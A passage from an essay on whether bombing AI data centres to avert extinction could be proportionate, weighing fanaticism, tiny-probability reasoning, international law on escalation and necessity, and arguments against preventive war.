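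His first argument resembles the devil's trades, and he concedes that a critic might stop trading. The second is harder to answer. Suppose a critic holds that no prize at odds of one in a billion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If a large enough prize at those odds could still be better than saving one life, then multiplying both sides by 1,000 reverses the critic's ranking, though the two choices have the same structure. If instead no prize at those odds is better than any sure good, however small, the critic must accept that somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, where an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

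Another of his arguments concerns places that nobody can affect. In a simplified version adapted from Kosonen, a distant planet has between 0 and 999,999 happy inhabitants, and every number is equally likely. One option on Earth adds one happy life for certain. The other adds 1,000,001 happy lives, but only if the planet is empty, which has a one-in-a-million chance. With the safe option, the total for both worlds is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000,000. The risky option gives the same totals with the same probabilities, except that 1,000,001 replaces 1,000,000, so it is better overall. Neither option changes anything on the planet. If the planet is therefore irrelevant, the risky option is better in itself, and the same construction works for a chance of one in a trillion.

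Anyone who rejects this argument has to say that what we ought to do on Earth can depend on our uncertainty about places we cannot affect. That is an odd consideration for a government deciding whether to bomb a data centre. But Kosonen points out that the argument's principle, that unaffected places are irrelevant, is less secure than it looks. In its general form, it contradicts the rule for comparing the two lists once gambles can have infinitely many results. A narrower version, limited to places whose fortunes are independent of ours, avoids the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism, but it needs its own justification. She considers the debate unresolved.

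Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This is a good reason not to dismiss a 1 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, which is above the break-even figure in the moderate case. It is a much weaker reason to let a chance of one in 10²⁶ decide anything.

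The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that following expected value gives good results only over a long run of choices, and that a human life is too short for fanatical gambles to succeed. Wilkinson answers that the run is much longer in morality because countless people are making choices, and if they take enough fanatical gambles between them, one will eventually succeed. This may be true of charity, but it is a poor reason to risk nuclear war or extinction, since a single loss could end the run of choices.

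### Setting a limit on value

One way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value has an upper limit. If humanity's whole future can be worth no more than 100 billion lives, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth at most 100,000 lives, and a war that killed a million people to achieve it would be disproportionate. But if the limit is 10 trillion, the same cut can be worth 10 million lives, and the war may be proportionate. Kosonen notes that a very high limit can still produce verdicts that seem fanatical, and the theory leaves open how high the limit should be.

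Beckstead and Thomas describe a stranger problem with putting an upper limit on value, which is meant to keep long shots from determining what we should do but can have the opposite effect. In a utopia whose records show an equally happy past, the world is already close to the limit if the records are accurate, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A few historians suspect that an earlier generation forged the records to hide a terrible past. If they are right, the world is far from the limit, and a benefit to a handful of people counts for much more. The utopians might therefore do better to choose an action that helps a handful of people only if this unlikely conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone if it is false.

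A limit on how bad an outcome can be judged to be would be dangerous in war. As the death toll rose and the outcome neared that limit, each further million deaths would count for less, and a general who had already destroyed fifty cities would have little reason to spare the next.

A government could avoid that by limiting only the value of future people and counting every living person's death in full. This fits the view, common in just war theory, that people who will never exist have no rights for a war to protect. If the limit were zero, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction could not outweigh more than 8,000 deaths. Anyone who thinks the loss of humanity's future is a great evil will find zero too low, but would have to defend some other limit.

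### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. It would let Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet in the Pascal's mugging case, but the proposed thresholds vary enormously. Kosonen lists some of them in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. Monton's own figure is one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks that reasonable people may set different thresholds.

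If a strike lowered extinction risk by one in a million, that reduction would count for nothing under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold. Under Monton's, which still rules out Pascal's mugging, it would count in full. With 500 trillion future people, the reduction could then justify a war that killed 400 million, so Monton's threshold would do little to restrain a government.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how one describes it. Kosonen observes that the chance of a catastrophic pandemic in any given hour may be tiny, so someone who ignored each hour separately would ignore the whole risk. A more careful version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. This solves the pandemic problem, but near the threshold a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in value. Kosonen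 adds that someone who followed tail discounting could end up paying for things they could have kept for free.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who ignores every risk below a threshold has no reason to prefer a smaller risk to a larger one when both fall below it, or a mild disaster to a severe one. In military planning, a coalition following Buffon's rule would not care whether a strike's chance of causing an accidental nuclear launch was one in 20,000 or one in 20 million, or whether the launch would destroy one city or a hundred. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, adds that some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore. The theory therefore needs a way to tell which improbable outcomes to ignore, and some ways of doing this bring the fanatical verdicts back.

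Some small probabilities may be more reasonable to ignore than others. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the odds of winning a lottery, from low degrees of belief that reflect ignorance of how the world works. A one-in-a-million estimate of a strike's chance of success is of the second kind, because no record of past strikes supports it and an honest adviser might as easily have said one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

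### Whether the objection applies to the 2023 call

Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in a 2007 blog post as an example of a fallacy. He has written that he is "against Pascal's Mugging" and that people concerned with existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts. Part of his reason was that some ways of reducing the risk have at least a medium chance of working and are a better use of money than long shots. He later regretted inventing the term, and has pointed out that high stakes do not make a probability low.

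His 2023 call is consistent with those statements. He thought extinction was the obvious result of building a superintelligence, and 8 billion deaths are enough for his argument without counting future people. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety also give high estimates of the chance of human extinction within a decade, such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. The claim that these estimates are much too high is a different objection from fanaticism.

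A forum post from April 2026, *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, argues that a choice is a mugging when your own action has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome, however likely the catastrophe is. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone, but whose airstrike has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it, is in much the same position as Pascal.

The table compares three strikes, each with the usual 20 per cent chance of success and 50 per cent chance of a fatal replacement. The second and third use the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.4 per cent risk of extinction from AI. The second assumes that all of that risk comes from the target, and the third assumes that only a hundredth of it does.

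| Danger from the target | Fall in extinction risk | Living people saved | Future people saved, on Sagan's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 points | 720 million | 45 trillion |
| 0.4% | 1 in 2,500 | 3.2 million | 200 billion |
| 0.004% | 4 in a million | 32,000 | 2 billion |

The fanaticism objection doesn't apply to the first row, where protecting people already alive can justify a strike that carries a substantial risk of nuclear war. It applies fully to the third row, where counting only the living would rule out a conventional war that killed a million people, but counting future people would allow a war that killed a billion. The second row is an intermediate case. Its chance of one in 2,500 is above even Buffon's threshold, so it is not negligible, but a supporter would still have to count future people to justify more than a very small risk of escalation.

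The third row is plausible. MIRI's drafters deliberately set their computing limits low, and a coalition enforcing them might consider a strike on one small project among many. Its lawyers might reply that enforcement works as a whole, even if no single strike makes much difference. Kosonen makes a similar argument using an asteroid heading for Earth. Each of many defence systems has only a tiny chance of hitting it, but together they will probably succeed. If every operator ignored their own tiny chance, nobody would fire and the asteroid would hit Earth.

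That is a good reason to judge the enforcement policy as a whole, as long as the coalition also adds up the escalation risks of all the strikes.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Cheney added that the question was not about analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence. Suskind argues that this thinking later shaped the Bush administration's wider policy, including on Iraq.

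Cheney's rule differs from fanaticism. A fanatic keeps the small probability and multiplies it by an enormous stake, whereas Cheney replaced the probability with 100 per cent. His rule therefore distorts the comparison even when the stakes are finite and exclude future generations. In the moderate case, if the project has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, the break-even escalation risk is 0.16 per cent. If the government treats that 1 per cent as a certainty, the break-even risk rises to 16 per cent.

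Like the precautionary principle, Cheney's doctrine also has trouble with choices that are dangerous either way, because a 1 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation would have to be treated as a certainty. The doctrine supports force only if one applies it to the enemy's weapon and not to the consequences of attacking.

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, then flew to Pakistan to press President Pervez Musharraf to investigate. A 1 per cent chance of a terrorist bomb was a good reason for that trip, and would have been even if nobody had called it a certainty. The United States did not bomb Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons, but it did invade Iraq, which had none to retaliate with.

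### Small chances of benefit and certain harm to bystanders

Another response to fanaticism is to refuse to add up the benefits. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are enjoying the game, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. Hurka's remark that a million people may not kill someone to avoid being tickled rests on a similar thought.

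One can try the same reasoning on small chances. Suppose a strike is certain to kill a child who lives beside a data centre, and lowers everyone else's risk of death by one in a million. In expectation, the strike saves 8,000 lives and takes one. Someone who compares people one at a time weighs the child's certain death against each other person's one-in-a-million reduction in risk. On that comparison the strike is wrong, even if trillions of future people would also benefit.

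This reasoning is stronger in one way when the risk is extinction, because everyone shares that risk. If a vaccine lowers each person's separate risk of death by one in a million, it will save about 8,000 people out of 8 billion. A strike that lowers the risk of extinction by the same amount will benefit either everyone or nobody. The chance that it benefits nobody is 999,999 in a million, so the child would almost certainly die without anyone being saved.

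But if the unlikely event occurs, each of 8 billion people loses as much as the child did. A critic of the strike therefore cannot dismiss their deaths as trivial, like a missed football match, and has to rely on their improbability. This again raises the question of how improbable a harm must be before it can be ignored.

Any strict rule of this kind also faces the objection that every policy exposes somebody to some risk of death. A government that builds a motorway knows that lorries will kill people on it, and most drivers gain only a slightly shorter journey. If small benefits could never add up to justify a death, the government could not build the road, license an airline or permit a chemical plant.

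Everyday precautions do not show that any sacrifice is worth making for a tiny chance. Some philosophers cite seat belts, which people wear even on trips where the chance of needing one is about one in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about one in 100, and that a driver who buckles up is following a general habit that reduces this larger risk. Roads may be acceptable for a similar reason. Over a lifetime, almost everyone they endanger also gains a great deal from them, through food deliveries, ambulances and work, so each person has reason to accept the risks along with the benefits for their own sake.

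One could try to justify a strike by the same standard. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, the average person benefits from the strike only if the escalation risk is less than 1.6 times the reduction in extinction risk. Comparing expected deaths gives the same ratio. For a strike that lowers extinction risk by one in a million, the escalation risk must be below 1.6 in a million, however many people might be born later. People who live where the missiles would fall face a greater risk than average and would need a larger benefit to offset it.

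The child beside the data centre cannot benefit from the strike. A motorway planner knows that some child will die but not which one, while the coalition can see this child's house on its satellite images. Supporters of the strike may say that this is only a difference in what the planners know, since a child dies either way. Even so, nobody could have asked the child beside the data centre to accept the strike for her own good. The coalition would have to justify killing her by the benefit to other people, and a one-in-a-million chance of saving them is a weak justification.

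## Why the law has no method for comparing two risks

International law contains one short passage on how a government should treat the risk of nuclear escalation when it judges proportionality. In that passage, paragraph 43 of the 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice responded to states that argued no nuclear response could be proportionate, because any use of nuclear weapons would probably lead to further exchanges and so carried an extremely strong risk of devastation. The Court neither accepted nor rejected their conclusion, and it declined to quantify the risk or to ask whether small tactical weapons might reduce it. It held only that the nature of nuclear weapons and the "profound risks" they bring are "further considerations to be borne in mind" by a state that believes it can respond proportionately.

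That is enough to make escalation legally relevant. A lawyer who advised a coalition to count only the thirty deaths at the data centre would have to explain why paragraph 43 did not apply. The paragraph concerns a state that uses nuclear weapons itself, while the coalition would fire conventional missiles. But the states' argument was about the nuclear exchanges that would follow, which do the same damage whoever fires the first nuclear weapon.

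The passage sets no level at which the risk becomes too high, so a government could bear in mind a one-in-five chance of nuclear war, launch the strike anyway and say that it had complied. The Court evidently thought that some risk might be acceptable, because in the previous paragraph it said that proportionality might not rule out nuclear weapons in every case of self-defence.

The Court also did not say who must prove what. Later in the opinion, when discussing the conduct of war, it found no sufficient basis for accepting the view of the states defending limited nuclear use, because none had shown that such use would not tend to escalate into all-out war. This suggests that a state wishing to run the risk should have to show that it can contain it. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the Court also made the United States prove that it had suffered an armed attack before it could claim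 self-defence. But a past attack is much easier to prove than a forecast, and the Court has not explained how a state would prove a forecast.

In the same opinion, the Court held that a threat to use force is unlawful if the use itself would be, and that this covers a defensive threat to do something that would "necessarily violate" necessity or proportionality. Yudkowsky wanted states to announce well in advance that they would bomb rogue data centres. A coalition that did so would need some view of the two risks years before it knew which project it might bomb or how the other government was likely to respond. But because the Court said "necessarily", the threat would be unlawful on this ground only if no strike of the kind it described could be proportionate.

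### Two dissents on escalation

The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote carried the finding. Two of the dissenters, Christopher Weeramantry and Rosalyn Higgins, objected for very different reasons.

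Weeramantry thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, he argued that proportionality requires measurement and that "one can measure only the measurable". Total devastation cannot be measured, so he concluded that the principle loses its meaning in a nuclear war. He cited Robert McNamara, a former American defence secretary, who found it inconceivable that a limited nuclear war would stay limited. He also cited reports of human and mechanical failures that could have started a war by accident. He called a cataclysmic exchange a risk that "no legal system can sanction", and said that no nation was entitled to risk the destruction of civilisation for its own benefit.

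Weeramantry's argument is strong against a state that wants to use nuclear weapons, but it helps little when a state must choose between two catastrophes. If nuclear devastation cannot be measured, neither can extinction, and proportionality then provides no grounds for condemning the strike or supporting it. A coalition would also say that it was acting for everyone's benefit, not its own. Weeramantry's evidence is mostly about what happens after the first nuclear explosion, whereas the coalition's first uncertainty is whether a conventional strike would lead to one.

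*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* argues that the Court avoided its job by listing the relevant rules and moving straight to its conclusion. Higgins wrote that judges cannot decline to decide because principles are broadly stated, since their role is to work out what such principles mean and apply them to particular cases.

Higgins did not fill the gap in *jus ad bellum* proportionality either, because she, like Ago, read it as limiting a response to what is needed to answer the attack. She dealt with escalation under the law on the conduct of war, listing it with blast and radiation among the harms that military necessity would have to outweigh. In her view, it could do so only in the most extreme circumstances, such as "defence against untold suffering or the obliteration of a State or peoples".

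This is the closest either dissent comes to a threshold. Human extinction would easily meet it in scale, but it does not specify how likely the harm must be. Higgins did not say whether a 5 per cent chance of obliteration counts as obliteration, as a twentieth of it, or as too uncertain to count. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's vice-president, also dissented. He thought that a nuclear depth charge against a submarine might be proportionate and that an attack killing many millions could not be, but most of the difficult cases lie between these examples.

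### Expected harm and anticipated advantage

Armed forces already compare forecasts under the proportionality rule of *jus in bello*. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" before either has happened. This raises the question of whether lawyers could use the same method for the decision to go to war.

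The usual criticism is that the rule has no common unit for weighing, say, civilian deaths against the destruction of a bridge. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give the same relative values to military advantage and injury to civilians, and suggested relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". Armies do use numbers, but for other purposes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than thirty civilians. They reportedly asked for it more than fifty times and always received it. The threshold determined who made the decision, but the defence secretary still had to judge whether the deaths would be excessive.

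The lack of a common unit matters less for a strike on a data centre, because the main items on both sides are human lives. The bigger problem is that the rule, as it stands, would probably exclude both of the risks that need comparing. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol, commanders should disregard advantages that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. A half-percentage-point fall in the chance of extinction, at some unknown date, might be both. Lawyers also ordinarily count only the civilian harm that an attack itself causes, not what the enemy later does in revenge.

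Higgins would count a broader range of advantages. She thought an attack with massive civilian casualties could be justified only if the advantage concerned a state's survival or sparing its population vast and severe suffering, and if there were no other way to destroy the target. A coalition could argue that preventing extinction is an advantage of this kind. But if it counted averting a remote danger as an advantage, it could hardly object to counting retaliation as a harm. It would still have to decide whether the harm was "excessive", with no more guidance than before.

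### Probability as a test of imminence

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups. One of them lists what a state should consider in deciding whether an attack is imminent:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether it would be part of a continuing pattern of attacks
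- its likely scale and the damage it would do
- whether there will be other chances to act effectively with less collateral harm

The British and Australian attorneys general endorsed this approach in 2017, so it has more official support than most scholarly proposals. It also considers probability and scale together, as a comparison of risks must. The last factor is especially useful for AI. If inspectors could still enter a data centre next month, or the coalition could cut off its power then without killing anyone, the case for bombing it today would be weaker.

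Bethlehem's list helps a state decide whether it may act yet, but not how much harm it may risk by acting. An attack could more readily count as imminent because it might do enormous damage, even if responding would be more dangerous still. The list understandably leaves out escalation, since it was written for attacks by armed groups, which do not have nuclear arsenals. A separate principle requires force to be proportionate to the threat but doesn't define "proportionate".

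A coalition could apply the same factors to nuclear retaliation, asking how probable it was, how soon it might come and how much damage it would do. That would be a fairer basis for the decision than examining the AI project alone. But the coalition would still have no rule for choosing between the two dangers when one was more likely and the other larger.

Kreß uses escalation differently, as a reason for choosing one general rule over another. He accepts that a country attacked by an armed group may defend itself, but on balance he thinks the law doesn't yet allow other states to come to its aid, mainly because of how the UN Charter came to be written. He notes that one reason for treating the two cases differently is that escalation becomes more likely when other states join in. Nobody would have to estimate that risk for a particular strike, because the rule would already reflect it.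 The same concern would apply to a coalition bombing a data centre, since several states would be acting together.

### Necessity and the Danube dams

The doctrine of necessity looks more promising, because it lets a state break an obligation to escape a greater danger. Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets the main conditions. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. AI extinction could count as the peril, and a nuclear war would certainly impair such interests, so the conditions cover both dangers.

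The leading case concerns a system of locks and power stations on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build in 1977. In 1989, Hungary suspended work and later abandoned part of the project, claiming a "state of ecological necessity". Among other things, it feared for the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, relied on other scientific studies and called Hungary's predictions exaggerated. According to one assessment quoted in the judgment, the plan was unacceptable, but nobody could say for certain that the harm would occur.

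In its 1997 judgment, the International Court of Justice accepted necessity as part of customary law, but only as an exception. It held that the state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met, and that fear of a possible peril is not enough. A distant peril could count as imminent if it was still "certain and inevitable". The peril Hungary claimed did not meet this test, and Hungary had other ways to respond.

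An extinction risk of 5 per cent fails that standard, and so does one of 50 per cent, however many lives are at stake, because the doctrine sets a minimum level of certainty and does not let a larger harm make up for a lower probability. The International Law Commission softened this a little in its commentary on Article 25, saying that some uncertainty about the future need not defeat a claim if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Nagy (2022) suggests that the Danube judgment might have been different if states had by then adopted principles such as precaution. Even a more generous court would be unlikely to treat a danger as clearly established while specialists' estimates of it ranged from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent.

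The doctrine is much less exact about the harm done by the act itself. Article 25 does not specify whether a strike that carries a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war would "seriously impair" the interests of the international community. Requiring near-certainty of that harm too would mean ignoring the escalation risk completely.

Two further conditions would probably defeat the coalition's necessity plea anyway. A state cannot rely on necessity if it has contributed to the situation, as the United States and China have by advancing AI. More important, necessity cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not depart from it. Most lawyers regard at least the ban on aggression as such a norm. Kreß goes further, holding that on a proper reading of the Charter, necessity cannot excuse any use of force that the Charter prohibits.

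This rules out a legal version of an argument that just war theory allows. Necessity is the closest legal equivalent to McMahan's lesser-evil justification, and it too recognises that the victims may still be owed something. Hungary, for example, accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea of necessity succeeded. But a coalition whose best moral argument was that bombing the data centre was the lesser evil could not use necessity to justify the bombing in law.

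### Precaution without force

Environmental law deals with uncertain dangers through the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, class extinction from AI as a risk whose very existence scientists dispute. They argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI before the dispute is settled.

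Lawyers disagree about how far the precautionary principle binds states. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as part of general international law. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend toward such recognition. The chamber also linked precaution to states' duty of care over the deep-seabed mining companies they sponsor, which applies when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024, the full Tribunal said that states must take a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

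Plausible indications of risk are far easier to show than a certain and inevitable peril, and the evidence about AI probably meets this lower standard. But meeting it creates a duty to control dangerous activities at home, assess their risks and cooperate. In the *MOX Plant* case, about a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the Tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information and work out suitable measures together.

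A government that let a reckless laboratory operate might well breach these duties. Other states could then demand that it stop, and perhaps seek compensation for any damage. Kreß distinguishes these consequences from those of self-defence, which obliges a state to tolerate force on its own territory. States may also respond to a breach with countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, but countermeasures may not include force. A coalition could reasonably cite Druzin and colleagues' case for regulation to support inspections or the closure of its own large clusters, but it would need another argument for an airstrike.

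Extending the precautionary principle to airstrikes would not provide a way to compare the two risks either. Nuclear retaliation also threatens serious and irreversible damage, so the principle would apply to both dangers, a difficulty that precautionary decision rules face in general. The phrase "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration implies that precautions have downsides, but it gives no way to measure them when the downside is a risk of war.

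### Two proposals for an explicit calculation

After the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, some American legal scholars proposed comparing such risks openly. John Yoo, who had worked in the US Justice Department from 2001 to 2003, argued in *Using Force* (2004) that the traditional test of imminence puts too much weight on how soon an attack will come. He wanted the test to also consider how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do, so that a destructive enough weapon could justify acting against a more distant or less likely threat. In its simplest form, the test multiplies the probability of an attack by the harm it would do and compares the result with the harm of using force.

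Multiplying probability by harm gives 400 million expected deaths for an AI project with a 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people. A government that relied on that figure alone would greatly overstate the justification for a strike, which in the moderate case used earlier saves only a tenth as many lives in expectation. Yoo was writing about enemies who might attack, and the calculation measures the size of such a threat, but proportionality depends on how much of the threat the force removes.

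Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, in *Optimal War and Jus ad Bellum* (2005), modelled the choice between attacking a "rogue" state early and waiting. Waiting may mean fighting a stronger enemy later, while attacking early may mean fighting a war that would never have come. Reduced to its core, and leaving out much of their analysis, the early attack is better if

*C*₁ < *p* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ is the cost of fighting now, *C*₂ is the cost of the later war and *p* is the probability that the later war happens. If fighting now would kill 10,000 people and fighting later would kill 100,000, the early attack is better when the later war is more than 10 per cent likely. Posner and Sykes concluded that under certain conditions it may be right to extend self-defence to pre-emptive attacks.

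If *C*₁ includes the chance of nuclear retaliation and the right-hand side accounts for the chance that the strike fails, this becomes the expected-value comparison worked through earlier. Lawyers could therefore adopt that comparison as their method, but it would have the same moral limits.

Using the formula as law is also open to objection because the result depends on a probability that the attacking government supplies, usually from secret intelligence. If an official in early 2003 had put a 50 per cent chance on Iraq giving terrorists a weapon that would kill a million people, a war that killed up to 500,000 would have been proportionate under the formula. Checking the arithmetic beforehand would not have exposed the mistake about Iraq's weapons.

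Courts would struggle to expose a bad estimate of risk afterwards. Judges can find out whether troops crossed a border, but not whether a 5 per cent estimate was right, because a danger that never materialised could have had a probability of 5 per cent or zero. At most they could check whether the government had consulted its own analysts, used the same figures in private and considered evidence against its view. Those checks would be useful, but they would catch dishonest estimates more easily than sincere but badly mistaken ones, and officials who believe that humanity is about to die are likely to be sincere in their estimates.

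Both proposals would also change the role of proportionality. Yoo, Posner and Sykes would use the calculation to help decide whether a state has a right to use force at all, which existing law treats as a separate and earlier question. Anyone who assumes such a right for the sake of argument can set this objection aside and use the formula only to test proportionality, but the doubts about its inputs remain.

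A supporter could reply that governments make estimates like these anyway, and that an official formula would at least force them to publish their assumptions. This is a serious advantage over paragraph 43, which a government can satisfy without disclosing anything. But a government would also know from a published threshold what figure it needs to reach.

### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. The case is a partial test of whether states treat escalation as a matter of proportionality. Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an existential and imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The United States claimed collective self-defence and said it meant to stop Iran from acquiring and using a nuclear weapon. Like a strike on a data centre, these attacks targeted facilities for what they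 might one day produce.

Much of the legal argument was about imminence. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic wrote on the day of the first Israeli attack that it was illegal even on the broadest plausible understanding of anticipatory self-defence, because there was little evidence that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon it did not yet have. Anyone who takes that view does not need to assess proportionality. Defenders of the strikes often stressed how terrible a nuclear attack on Israel would be, and so treated the scale of the harm as a reason to act sooner, much as Yoo had proposed.

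The leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and in the same statement called for de-escalation in the Middle East. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described the American strikes as a dangerous escalation and a direct threat to international peace. Both appealed for restraint, but neither argued that the risk of a wider war made the strikes legally disproportionate.

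The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 shows how much that kind of assessment would have to include. Iran's retaliation reached the Gulf states, where its drones damaged the Amazon data centres described earlier. If foreseeable retaliation counts as harm caused by the original use of force, the assessment must include such losses from the start. Otherwise, a government could plan a war expecting its neighbours to suffer and still call it proportionate.

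Neither conflict required anyone to say how much risk of nuclear retaliation would be too much, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore weakest on that risk, which matters most in the comparison when the target is a nuclear-armed state.

### A defect or a safeguard

One can regard the lack of a method as a defect. Higgins's complaint supports this view, since courts often turn vague standards into workable tests, and some have compared risks. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner was negligent after his barge broke loose in New York harbour. Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if he skips a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. It seems strange that judges can do this for barges but have nothing to offer when billions of lives are at stake.

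A decision to risk nuclear war differs from a harbour accident case in four ways. Harbour accidents happen often enough to leave a record, a judge decides after the event, an insurer can pay for the owner's wrong decision, and the owner does not write the evidence.

The lack of a method can also be read as a safeguard, because states that may not go to war on a forecast are less likely to start a war over a mistaken one. The Charter does allow force in response to a predicted danger, but it leaves the prediction to the Security Council, which can find a threat to the peace and authorise force before any attack has happened. This requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. The Council has no formula for comparing risks, but governments with different interests and intelligence have to accept the same forecast. The process might work against North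 Korea if the five permanent members agreed, but Russia could veto the use of force against the Russian cluster in Yudkowsky's example.

The safeguard reading fits the rules on when a state may use force. The requirement of an armed attack and the role of the Security Council both help prevent a government from starting a war based on its own predictions. The reading fits proportionality less well, because nobody seems to have designed this part of the law to keep forecasts out. Kreß describes governments' reluctance to accept a test that might make them stop fighting early, but this reluctance protects their own freedom of action more than it protects peace. The Court left the risk of escalation unquantified in 1996 because it did not need a figure to answer the question before it.

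Assuming that a coalition has some right to bomb an AI data centre sets aside the requirement that does most to stop speculative dangers from justifying war. Proportionality alone would then have to stop them, and at present it requires a government only to consider the nuclear risk.

A court could do slightly better, without adopting a formula, by applying the same standard of evidence to both dangers. If it required the certainty demanded in the Danube case, it would disregard both, and the coalition would have killed thirty people to prevent a danger it could not establish. If it accepted plausible indications, it would have to count both, and the result would again depend on how likely each was. The coalition could win easily only if the court accepted plausible indications of extinction but demanded near-certainty about retaliation.

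## What follows if every state may reason this way

If the United States may bomb a Chinese data centre because it fears the AI inside, China may bomb an American one for the same reason. The calculations so far have covered one strike by one coalition. Other governments can use any argument that justifies that strike, and some of them will use it badly.

The legal philosopher David Luban argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that we should judge preventive war as a rule open to all states, by what would happen if most of them followed it most of the time. He accepts that a state may sometimes be right to think that fighting now is better than fighting later, but argues that a general permission to act on that thought would still do more harm than good, for four reasons. It would allow many more wars. Governments would start them based on forecasts, which even honest officials make badly and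 cannot check afterwards. Rivals would have more reason to fear each other. Dishonest governments would exaggerate the threats they faced. Luban relies least on the fourth reason, because the others hold even when every government is sincere. He cites Henry Kissinger's warning, before the invasion of Iraq, that a universal right of prevention would let India and Pakistan attack each other.

### One strike and the strikes that follow it

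In the moderate case used earlier, a strike saves 40 million expected lives. If its escalation risk is 0.5 per cent, it also causes 25 million expected deaths, so it passes the expected-value test by 15 million lives. Another government might then treat the strike as a precedent and bomb a harmless project at the same escalation risk. The second strike would cause 25 million expected deaths and save no one, so the two together would do more harm than good. The first strike therefore fails the test if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of leading to such a second strike. If the second strike were as well founded as the first, the net gain would double, so the result depends heavily on how often other governments would be right.

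Nobody could measure that 60 per cent. In an interview with William Gildea, *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, the philosopher David Rodin calls arguments of Luban's kind attractive but doubts that anyone can know the long-run effects of such a rule. Luban's fairly crude historical evidence is that states that treated aggressive war as ordinary policy killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. But a coalition that wants to strike also relies on long-range forecasts, so it can't dismiss Luban's argument on the ground that Luban does too.

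Rivals would become more dangerous because each would have more reason to attack first. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, argues that where states generally do not attack first, each can wait, because its rival is probably waiting too. If one of them announces that it will attack threats early, its rival has a reason to attack before that happens, which gives the first state a reason to attack earlier still. Shue quotes Luban, who writes that the doctrine "actually makes rival states into potential threats to each other".

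Shue makes an exception for enemies who are determined to attack whatever one does, since a threat cannot make them more hostile. That exception might cover a misaligned superintelligence, but the coalition would be bombing a government's property, and governments respond to threats.

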